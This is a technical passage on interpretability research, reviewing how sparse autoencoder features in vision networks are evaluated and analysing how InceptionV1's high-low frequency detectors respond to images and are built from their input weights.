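This suggests that Gorton's double-curve feature, if its two orientations are opposite, may reflect part of the network's code for orientation rather than a failure of the SAE. But a ring of ordinary curve detectors, each responding to a narrow range of angles, would also produce components that repeat two or three times, because a narrow peak is a sum of such waves. So the percentages alone don't show that the network uses the components separately.

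Blocks can also give a shorter description of the activations. Stating which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 bits for 30 of 3,000 separate directions. However, describing each active block also takes several numbers. On DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINO, Fel and colleagues found that the total description was shortest with two to four directions per block.

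The analysis of InceptionV1 is about curves. High-low frequency detectors also differ in orientation, depending on which way their high-frequency side faces, so the same method could test whether they form a loop too.

### SAEs and simpler methods on DINOv3

Feature splitting and fragmented loops matter less if SAEs still find more recognisable concepts than older methods. Beattie and colleagues compared the two on ADE20K, a set of scene photographs in which people have labelled the objects and surfaces pixel by pixel. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on DINOv3's final-layer activations for patches of ImageNet photographs. They also fitted k-means, PCA and SemiNMF, a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the strengths. None of the methods used ADE20K labels to learn its dictionary.

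For each ADE20K class, the team then looked for the feature whose strength best predicted whether a patch belonged to the class. Average precision measures how well that feature ranks patches of the class above other patches, where 1 is perfect. Purity is the share of the feature's 16 strongest patches that belong to the class. In the last column, a class counts as found if its best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3.

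| Method | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

The standard SAE found over three times as many classes as PCA or SemiNMF. Part of this advantage may come from its size, because PCA had only 256 directions to match to the classes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had features and did worst on every measure except purity. However, k-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster, which makes it a poor way to rank patches.

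K-means looks better by other measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scored directions with an interpretability index and found that directions from an early SAE scored higher than single neurons but lower than directions from k-means. This is consistent with the high purity of k-means in the ADE20K test. Its clusters can look very consistent to a person while covering only a small part of each class.

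ADE20K has classes such as "person" and "toilet" but none for a frequency transition, and a network's last layer is a poor place to look for one. Beattie and colleagues' experiment on butterflies is more relevant in method. They wanted to find small differences in wing pattern between subspecies that look almost identical, and ranked the SAE features by

selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in the two groups and U/(n₁n₂) is the share of cross-group pairs in which the image from the first group activates the feature more strongly. If that share is 90 percent, the selectivity is 0.8. In all three pairs of subspecies, the top-ranked feature corresponded to a trait that biologists already used to tell them apart. The same formula could rank features by how well they separate images that are sharp on the left from images that are sharp on the right.

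### Tests against annotations and edited images

A feature may match a label only because it responds to something that often appears beside the labelled thing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore tested matches by editing images. They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for CUB, a dataset with detailed annotations of birds, and COCO, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes.

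They first matched up to three features to each annotation, counting the concept as present if any of the matched features was active. They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall. An image generator then changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. People checked the edits. The final score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

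where Δ_add is the average change in the on-or-off response of the features matched to the new attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the old attribute. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 30 percent of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 20 percent, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5.

The score fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE or random activations. Some popular measures failed this check. One measures the similarity between the images that activate a feature most strongly, and it barely distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. Another compares the neighbourhoods of images before and after encoding, and it gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained one.

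For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with annotations improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that happens to fit the labels. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. In every case, SAE features matched the annotations much less closely than classifiers trained on the labels did, so the networks' outputs contained information about the attributes that no small group of SAE features captured.

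Part of this gap may come from how the test combines features. It checks whether any feature in a set is active, which can recover a concept split into spots on sparrows and spots on woodpeckers, but not one that requires two features at once, such as one for spots and one for the breast.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study combinations in which all the features must be active. A single feature with a ReLU divides activation space with a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if the concept lies entirely on one side and everything else lies on the other. Suppose one direction in a layer measures how fine the detail is, from 0 to 10, and the concept is medium detail, from 4 to 6. No single threshold isolates it, but a feature for "above 4" and a feature for "below 6" together do. On DINOv3 outputs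 for ten ImageNet classes, combining five features raised the F1 score for tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the images that activate a unit form a set of their own, even if people have no word for it. On this view, a unit can look polysemantic because that word is missing. They cite Nick Cammarata's (2026) argument that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. High-low frequency detectors, which at first matched no familiar concept, show how this could happen.

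### Random baselines

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline because it hasn't adapted to the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines by fixing one part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions, and another fixed the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Their main tests used language models, so the results may not carry over to vision networks.

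The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on all four standard tests:

| Test | Soft-frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These directions were less random than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so it can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of something it learned. Baselines with a completely fixed part did worse. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and they scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the fact-changing test, where the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. Even so, scores that high from random directions are a reason for caution, because a dictionary of tens of thousands of features will contain some that fit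 a concept by luck.

The team also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent, and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, and rare ones are the easiest to miss. Beattie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs of fish, where SAEs recovered common body parts more reliably than rare ones.

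Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of SAEs. Defenders of SAEs can point out that trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones on the edited images of Klotz and colleagues. That comparison doesn't fully answer the criticism, because it didn't include partly frozen SAEs, which would be much harder to beat.

### Different features from different training runs

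If an SAE found the network's own features, training it again from different random weights should give the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that large SAEs trained on the same layer of a language model shared only about 30 percent of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

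Features that differ between runs can still be meaningful. Suppose a network represents curve orientation as a loop and an SAE covers it with eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Another run could place all eight directions 20 degrees further round and reconstruct the activations just as well. The individual features would differ, but both runs would have found the loop. Researchers could see this agreement by comparing the space that groups of features cover, rather than comparing features one by one. For high-low frequency detectors, they should check whether each run covers every orientation of the transition, as well as whether particular detectors reappear.

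### Human judgements of interpretability

Many evaluations of SAEs use measures that people haven't checked. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such measures agree with each other. The hypothesis is that each of the nearly perpendicular directions in superposition corresponds to a concept people can understand. The team trained three types of SAE on three vision networks and three datasets, giving 27 combinations.

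One method estimates how understandable a feature is by cutting images into 4-by-4 grids and having a model caption every cell. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and proposes a concept. It then uses the concept to predict the activation in each cell of ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

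The SAEs explained 89 to 99 percent of the variance in the networks' activations, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the seven measures the team compared were no more than moderately correlated. Sparser SAEs also tended to have directions further from perpendicular, the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest.

This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. In the standard SAEs, about half of all features were active at once, and in the TopK SAEs about a fifth were. Only the third type, which adds features one at a time to reduce the remaining error, was sparse, with under 1 percent active. Much of the link between sparsity and the angles could therefore come from other differences between the three designs. The captions may also leave out what a feature responds to. Each caption describes only one cell of the grid, so it could easily omit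 a frequency transition between two cells.

The team checked the score with 16 people, who did the same task for two features. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The agreement is probably real, but the sample is too small to show how strong it is.

Larger human studies have mostly tested single units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced. A person sees the images that activate a unit the most and the least, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Another team used the task to test 80 features from each of nine vision and vision-language networks, and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. Researchers using a later version, which replaced the people with a measure of how similar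 images look, traced the differences between networks mainly to a small share of very confusing units, which they linked to superposition.

The choice task suits frequency transitions because people don't have to name the pattern. Someone could choose correctly just by noticing that the fine detail is always on the left. But someone with the wrong label in mind might also choose correctly if the new images happened to fit both that label and the actual pattern. A high score shows that a unit's preferences are consistent enough for people to predict, but not which property of the images they used.

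## What high-low frequency detectors respond to

Fifteen of the 256 units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer are high-low frequency detectors. Each responds when there is high frequency on one particular side of its receptive field and low frequency on the other. These units were harder to predict than curve detectors, which surprised few people because neuroscientists had already found cells in animals that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors briefly in 2020, and Schubert, Voss and colleagues examined them in detail the following year in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Other convolutional networks have similar units, and mouse visual cortex has neurons that respond similarly.

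Suppose a unit seems to respond to fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right. Several other kinds of unit could give the same impression:

- a one-sided detail unit, which responds to fine detail on the left and ignores the right
- a contrast unit, which responds when the left has stronger contrast than the right
- a boundary unit, which responds where one object ends and another begins
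- an unsigned transition unit, which responds to any frequency transition, whichever side is fine

Schubert and colleagues recorded responses to optimized images, photographs and artificial patterns. These differ in which of the alternatives they can rule out.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases a unit's activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain that this fails if the pixels can change freely, because the result is mostly fine noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. They think an important part of the cause is the fine pattern that strides and pooling create in the gradient.

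Researchers therefore use regularizers, which push the image to look more natural. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. Others randomly shift, rotate and resize the image, so that only patterns robust to small changes remain. A third approach uses a model trained on real images, but it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from that model.

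The 2017 article mostly combined random transformations with a change of coordinates, in which the program adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixels. In the notation of *Feature Accentuation* (2024), it searches for

z* = argmax_z f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

where z lists the waves, F⁻¹ turns them into pixels, τ is a random transformation and f is the unit's activation. The program took 2,560 steps. At each one it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

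Images optimised to activate high-low frequency detectors show a dense, fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. The fine pattern is always green and magenta, so these units may also have a slight colour preference. Schubert and colleagues argue that the images establish a causal link between the pattern and the unit's activation, because every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed to activate the unit more strongly.

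### How the method favours some frequencies

That argument is too strong for this kind of unit, because the method affects how fine or coarse the image is. The 2017 article scales the waves to have equal energy, as measured in natural images, where amplitude is roughly proportional to 1/frequency. A step of a given size in z therefore changes a wave with 4 cycles per image about seven times as much as one with 28. The optimization can end at one of many local peaks, which are images that no small change would improve, and the scaling can affect which one it reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't sure whether the scaling does this or only speeds up the optimization, but with all other regularizers turned off, the scaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Random shifts also work against fine patterns. A 2-pixel shift swaps light and dark in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels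 but hardly alters a wave 100 pixels long.

If a unit responded only to fine detail on the left of the image, the program would fill the left with fine detail. Nothing on the right would affect the activation, so the right would stay roughly as it started, and in these coordinates random noise starts out smooth and cloudy. The finished image would look much like one for a high-low frequency detector.

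The method treats left and right alike, so it can't produce the whole pattern by itself. The difference between the sides must come from the unit, especially since the fine side faces different ways for different units. Whether the smooth side affects the unit's response is still uncertain. One test would be to start from an image with fine detail on both sides and see whether the optimization removes it from one of them. Repeating the optimization with several different scalings would also help.

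### The diversity term

A single optimized image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes a way to make several images at once and reward differences between them. For images a and b with Gram matrices G_a and G_b, the diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each written out as one long list. The program maximises this together with the activations. For unit 143 in mixed4a, ordinary optimization gave an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it agreed, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

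Schubert and colleagues added a diversity term when optimizing images for unit 136 in mixed3a. The images varied, but all of them kept the contrast between high and low frequency. This is good evidence that the unit has no unrelated, equally strong preference. It is weaker evidence about whether the unit needs the high frequency on a particular side, at least if the term uses Gram matrices. These ignore position, so swapping the two halves of an image hardly changes its matrix. Including an image with the sides reversed would therefore add almost nothing to the diversity score, even if the unit responded to it.

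### When visualizations mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualization can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They took a unit F in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for optimized images. They then combined the three in a new unit, A, which works roughly like this:

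B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 5. On a photograph, B = 0 and C = 5, so A matches the feather unit. On an optimized image, B = 3 and C = 0, so A matches the doughnut unit. Visualizing A therefore produces a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Changing the visualizations of the whole last layer in this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

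The team also tested the ordinary InceptionV1, which no one has tampered with. They visualized the output units for ten classes and compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. Scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low scores don't seem to be due only to the visualizations being unfamiliar, because photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes scored much higher in all but the last few layers.

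The result applies less directly to high-low frequency detectors. The visualizations were of output units, whose activations depend on the whole network, whereas only three convolutional stages come before mixed3a. A fairer check would compare conv2d2 activations for a detector's visualization with those for photographs that activate the same detector.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a unit's response is highest and lowest generally isn't enough to predict the rest. Suppose a unit's response depends on how much finer the left of an image is than the right, on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit stays inactive up to 0.5, and then its response rises to a maximum at 1. Another unit's response reaches the same maximum by 0.5 and stays there. The two could have identical visualizations, but at 0.5 one is inactive and the other is fully active. This worst-case proof doesn't show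 how often trained units differ this much. In earlier experiments, people using visualizations could predict better than chance which photographs activate a unit, although example photographs helped them more. The team recommends using visualizations for exploring and other methods for confirming.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* offers a partial answer to this criticism. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

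f(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

where a gives the activations in a chosen layer and λ sets how closely they must match those of the original photograph. With a moderate λ, images optimized for a class produced activations that were, on average, more similar to those of real photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. With λ = 0, the activations moved away from natural ones, much as those of conventional visualizations do.

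The study therefore supports the criticism of conventional visualizations and proposes a replacement. Some of the improvement follows from the design, because the penalty favors natural activations. The new images can also mislead. When the team optimized a photograph of an iguana for "school bus", the image changed greatly, although nothing in the original had activated that class. The team suggests masking the result with a map of the regions that contributed to the original activation.

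This method is also useful for high-low frequency detectors because, if the starting photograph has fine detail everywhere, a smooth side can't be left over from the starting noise.

### Photographs that activate the units

Schubert and colleagues also searched the ImageNet training set for the crops that most strongly activate unit 136. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background. Examples include the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. From these crops alone, one could easily conclude that the unit detects object boundaries.

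Other crops make that unlikely. In one, the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, so both sides belong to the same object. In another, the fine detail is the text of a watermark, which isn't part of any object in the scene. The unit can therefore respond to a frequency transition where no object ends. A plain red mug in front of a plain white wall might be an example of the opposite case, an object boundary with no frequency transition. Top examples can't test that case, because a photograph that doesn't activate the unit would never be among them.

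The crops are also evidence against a one-sided detail unit, which would respond to gravel or grass that filled its whole receptive field. Some of its top crops should therefore have fine detail on both sides, but according to Schubert and colleagues, every crop has one area of high frequency and another of low frequency. A contrast unit is harder to rule out because blurring lowers contrast, so such a unit would favour many of the same photographs.

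Top examples are also an extreme sample. With about 1.3 million training images and a 28-by-28 grid, each unit in mixed3a has roughly a billion activations, so the top hundred are one in ten million. A unit whose strongest activations all come from strong frequency transitions might also respond moderately to ordinary edges, and the top crops would not reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues note that their proof extends to top photographs for a similar reason, although photographs avoid the problem of unnatural activations.

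Sampling images at several levels of activation reduces this bias. When Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, moderately activating images mostly contained imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different orientation, which supported the label. The published crops for unit 136 all come from the highest level. A sample from lower levels could show whether the unit's response fades as the frequency difference shrinks or something else starts to activate it.

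### Artificial patterns

Photographs vary in many ways at once, so Schubert and colleagues also made artificial images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one. They varied the orientation of the whole pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. They then plotted each unit's responses against both properties in a graph called a two-dimensional tuning curve.

Each of the fifteen units responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. This pattern makes it less likely that the units are unrelated detectors that happen to respond strongly to a few of the same photographs.

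Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees swaps its high- and low-frequency sides. A unit that responded to the transition regardless of which side was which would therefore have two peaks, 180 degrees apart. Each high-low frequency detector responds only to a limited range of orientations, which rules this out.

A one-sided detail unit would also prefer a single range of orientations, so orientation alone can't exclude it. Changing the ratio between the frequencies can help if the fine side stays the same. As the coarse side gradually becomes finer, a high-low frequency detector should respond less and less, while a one-sided detail unit should keep responding. Changing only the fine side would affect both.

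Olah and colleagues suggest another test, which they used for curve detectors. They rotated photographs that activated one unit and checked whether a unit with a neighbouring orientation responded instead. This gives less control but keeps the mixture of textures and colours found in real images.

### Earlier measurements with gratings

Researchers had already measured how units respond to spatial frequency, but they used images with the same frequency throughout. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) tested channels in VGG-16 and other networks with gratings, regular patterns of light and dark waves. They used circular gratings of fixed contrast to measure sensitivity to frequency, and straight gratings of one frequency to measure sensitivity to orientation. For each image, they averaged a channel's activation over all positions.

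Their orientation score adds up how far the response falls below its peak:

μ = Σ_θ (a(θ) − a_max)²

where a(θ) is the average activation at orientation θ. A channel with responses of 10, 2, 2 and 2 at four orientations scores 192, and one that always gives 10 scores 0. The frequency score adds up how steeply a channel's response changes with frequency, with more weight on the frequencies that people see best. Channels with high scores on both measures were better at predicting people's judgements of image quality, which was the purpose of the study.

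Tests with single-frequency gratings would probably miss a high-low frequency detector. A grating has the same frequency on both sides, so the detector might respond weakly at every frequency and seem insensitive to frequency, even though its response depends on it. A straight grating also looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, except for a shift of the waves, so it can't show whether the detector responds more strongly when the high frequencies are on a particular side.

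### Controls for a stricter test

The artificial patterns that Schubert and colleagues used don't rule out some alternative explanations. The table lists four controls that a strict test would include, and whether the study reports them.

| Control | What it would rule out | Reported in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed polarity | An unsigned transition unit | Yes, through the full rotation |
| Matched contrast | A contrast unit | No |
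| Matched mean brightness | A unit that prefers one side to be lighter | No |
| No brightness edge at the border | An ordinary edge detector | No |

Contrast is the most important gap, because it also varies with frequency in the photographs. Giving both patterns the same amplitude would match their pixel contrast, but the network's first layers may still respond more strongly to one frequency than the other. Testing several contrast levels on each side would be safer. If a unit still prefers the fine pattern on its usual side when the coarse pattern has twice the contrast, it isn't responding to contrast alone.

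Mean brightness is easy to match for fine patterns but not for coarse ones. Suppose each side of the receptive field is 20 pixels wide. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels completes five full cycles in that width, so its light and dark parts cancel. A 40-pixel wave completes only half a cycle, and if that half is the light one, the side is brighter than mid-grey by an average of 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the wave's amplitude. Moving the waves to different starting positions would make the coarse side lighter as often as darker, and the responses could then be averaged.

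The border between the two patterns forms an ordinary edge wherever a light part of one meets a dark part of the other, and a detector for light-to-dark edges would also prefer a limited range of orientations. Blending the patterns over a few pixels would soften the edge. Varying the waves' starting positions would help too, because an edge detector would then respond equally often to both polarities of the frequency transition, while a high-low frequency detector would still prefer one.

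## How the weights build and use high-low frequency detectors

The weights leading into a high-low frequency detector show how it combines its inputs, which its responses don't show. For example, these weights show whether fine detail on the detector's low-frequency side inhibits it. The weights leading out of the detector show which later units could use its output.

### Why one linear filter isn't enough

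A linear filter's output is a weighted sum of pixels. If mid-grey counts as zero, swapping light and dark in an image reverses the sign of that sum. The swap doesn't move the frequency transition or change which side has the finer detail. A filter that outputs 5 for a transition therefore outputs −5 when light and dark are swapped, and the network turns −5 into zero.

Taking the absolute value would solve that problem, but the response would still depend on the pattern's position. The filter (+1, +1, −1, −1) / 4 gives 1 on the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the filter covers +1, −1, −1, +1 and gives 0. A linear filter responds to a particular arrangement of light and dark, but a frequency transition can occur with many different arrangements.

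A network can get round this by first measuring how strong each frequency is near each location, regardless of sign, and then comparing neighbouring locations.

### A detector for a row of pixels

A fine pattern repeats +1, −1, and a coarse pattern repeats +1, +1, −1, −1. For neighbouring pixels a and b, |a − b| / 2 measures rapid change and |a + b| / 2 measures slow change. H and L are the respective averages of these two quantities over one side of the row.

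In the fine pattern, neighbours are always opposite, so H = 1 and L = 0. In the coarse pattern, they are opposite half the time and equal half the time, so H and L are both 0.5. A detector for high frequency on the left and low frequency on the right can then compute

D = H_left + L_right − H_right − L_left

| Left side | Right side | D | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
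| Coarse | Fine | 0.5 + 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |

Swapping light and dark, or sliding either pattern along the row, leaves these scores unchanged. A greater difference in frequency raises the score. If the right side has four +1s followed by four −1s, its H is 0.25 and its L is 0.75, so D = 1.5.

A difference in contrast can still make the detector respond where the frequency doesn't change. With the fine pattern on both sides and twice the contrast on the left, D = 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a real transition. The low-frequency terms prevent some of these false responses. With the coarse pattern on both sides and twice the contrast on the left, the high-frequency terms alone would give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the low-frequency terms subtract 0.5, so the total is 0.

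### The filter-rectify-filter model

Vision scientists use the same sequence of steps to explain how people see a border between two textures of equal average brightness, such as an animal's fur against a forest floor. In the filter-rectify-filter model, small filters measure fine patterns, rectification removes the sign of their outputs, and larger filters then compare the results across space. Each step corresponds to an operation in a convolutional network. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, for example, builds its version from Gabor filters (small patches of stripes), ReLU, max pooling and a small neural network.

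*Modeling second-order boundary perception* (DiMattina and Baker, 2019) fitted the second-stage filters to people's answers. Observers looked at textures whose contrast changed across a slanted border and reported which way the border leaned. When the choice was between two diagonals at right angles, the best-fitting weights formed a step, roughly constant and positive over one whole side and negative over the other. When the border leaned only 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, people relied mainly on the texture near it. In another experiment, the texture contained elements at two orientations, and the answers supported a model whose second-stage filters combine orientations.

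In *Task-dependent contribution to edge-based versus region-based texture perception*, Gheorghiu, Diggiss and Kingdom (2024) found a similar dependence on the task for three of the five kinds of texture change they tested, at least when the changes were gradual in scale. The three participants were the researchers, and they did not test changes in spatial frequency.

Experiments on contrast borders are only indirect evidence about frequency transitions. The usual model also filters each frequency channel separately across space, whereas D combines two channels with opposite signs. *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis* (Okada and Motoyoshi, 2021) extended the model's second stage to analyse patterns across orientation and frequency as well as space. Okada and Motoyoshi made artificial versions of 300 natural textures, and eight people ranked how closely each resembled its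 original. Versions that preserved the extended set of measurements looked slightly more like the originals than versions that preserved only the spatial ones. Okada and Motoyoshi suggest that a convolutional network continues the same kind of analysis through more layers.

### Two groups of inputs

Schubert and colleagues considered two ways a high-low frequency detector in mixed3a could get its orientation. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already have units that respond to transitions in particular directions, and mixed3a might only refine them. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors this way, from simpler curve detectors. Alternatively, conv2d2 might provide units for fine and coarse textures, and each detector might get its orientation from where its weights to those units are positive or negative.

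The weights into unit 110 of mixed3a fit the second account. Most of its strong inputs fall into two groups. Units in one group excite it from the left side of its window and inhibit it from the right, and units in the other group do the reverse. The same two groups also feed the other high-low frequency detectors, with the excitatory and inhibitory areas rotated to different angles. One group seems to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

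Earlier layers take care of rectification. Many filters in the first layer, conv2d0, come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so one is active where the other is not. Some units in conv2d1 add the two outputs of such a pair. If d is the output of one filter before rectification, the sum is

ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d|

This is the absolute value that the row-of-pixels detector needs. The resulting units respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark.

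### Factorizing the weights

Sorting inputs into two groups by eye is open to wishful thinking, so Schubert and colleagues also factorized the weights of six detectors. Let W_k(p, c) be the weight to detector k from conv2d2 unit c at position p in the detector's window. One-sided NMF with two factors approximates it as

W_k(p, c) ≈ A_k(p) h(c) + B_k(p) l(c)

The non-negative numbers h(c) and l(c) measure how much each unit belongs to each factor. The method is one-sided because the spatial weights A_k(p) and B_k(p) can have either sign. Ordinary NMF would require these weights to be non-negative too, so it could not represent inhibition.

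For example, suppose a detector has two fine-texture inputs and two coarse-texture inputs. Its weights on these inputs, in that order, are (4, 2, −2, −1) on the left and (−4, −2, 2, 1) on the right. One-sided NMF can describe all eight weights with two factors. The fine factor is (2, 1, 0, 0), with spatial weights of +2 on the left and −2 on the right. The coarse factor is (0, 0, 2, 1), with spatial weights of −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

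The real factorization gave one factor whose feature visualization shows a generic fine pattern and another whose visualization shows a coarse one. Schubert and colleagues call them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Each draws on several units in conv2d2, with the five largest contributions ranging from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. Factorizing the connections to conv2d1, a layer earlier, gave a similar pair.

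The spatial weights of the two factors are nearly mirror images in sign. Where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it by a similar amount, so B_k(p) ≈ −A_k(p) and the weights are roughly

W_k(p, c) ≈ A_k(p) [h(c) − l(c)]

A factorization that allowed negative numbers everywhere could describe the circuit with a single factor, "fine minus coarse". The split into two factors comes partly from requiring that unit contributions not be negative, so evidence that the factors respond to different things has to come from images.

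Schubert and colleagues measured each factor's response to artificial patterns, which they rotated to different orientations. Each pattern had the same frequency throughout, from one to ten cycles across the image. Orientation made little difference. After averaging over orientations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The HF-factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the fine side of the detectors' feature visualizations.

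The weights suggest that a high-low frequency detector does more than detect fine detail on one side, because fine detail on the wrong side has negative weights. Judging by the weights, stronger contrast on a detector's fine side should also raise its response if the texture there is fine and lower it if the texture is coarse enough. A unit that only compares contrast would respond to both textures. Artificial patterns could test this prediction directly.

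### The bottleneck before mixed3a

W_k(p, c) isn't a set of numbers that the network stores. Between conv2d2 and these detectors, InceptionV1 has a bottleneck, a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, followed by a 3-by-3 convolution. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the rectification between them. The results are called expanded weights. If b labels the units in the bottleneck,

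W_k(p, c) = Σ_b V_k(p, b) U(b, c)

Suppose a bottleneck unit has a weight of +1 from a fine-texture unit and −1 from a coarse-texture unit. On a coarse texture its total is negative, so it outputs zero and has no effect on the next layer, even though the expanded weights predict one. The expanded weights are a reasonable guide to what can excite or inhibit a detector, but the actual effect depends on which bottleneck units are active, so the strength of the inhibition remains uncertain.

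The bottleneck could also make the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would, because passing many channels through a few is itself a kind of factorization. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge this and point to similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

Unit 181 in conv2d2 is an input that doesn't fit the two-factor account neatly. It responds to a contrast between two textures, and a high-low frequency detector could use that spatial arrangement directly. If unit 70 in mixed3a did so, the weights from 181 to 70 should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the border would be. Instead, they resemble the weights from other fine-texture units, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 may simply respond more strongly to fine patterns.

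### How parts without an orientation produce one

An analogy with ordinary edge detection helps here. The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector in image processing, has the weights

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +2 | 0 | −2 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 |

An edge detector with a 1-2-1 pattern in its columns of weights can detect where the left of an image patch is lighter than the right. Schubert and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the weights leading to high-low frequency detectors. These weights act on measures of fine and coarse texture instead of brightness, so a high-low frequency detector resembles an edge detector for fineness.

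Rotating the weights by 90 degrees gives a detector for transitions between top and bottom, with the same inputs. Intermediate directions need no new inputs either. If G_x is the difference in fineness between left and right and G_y the difference between top and bottom, a detector that prefers direction θ can compute

cos θ · G_x + sin θ · G_y

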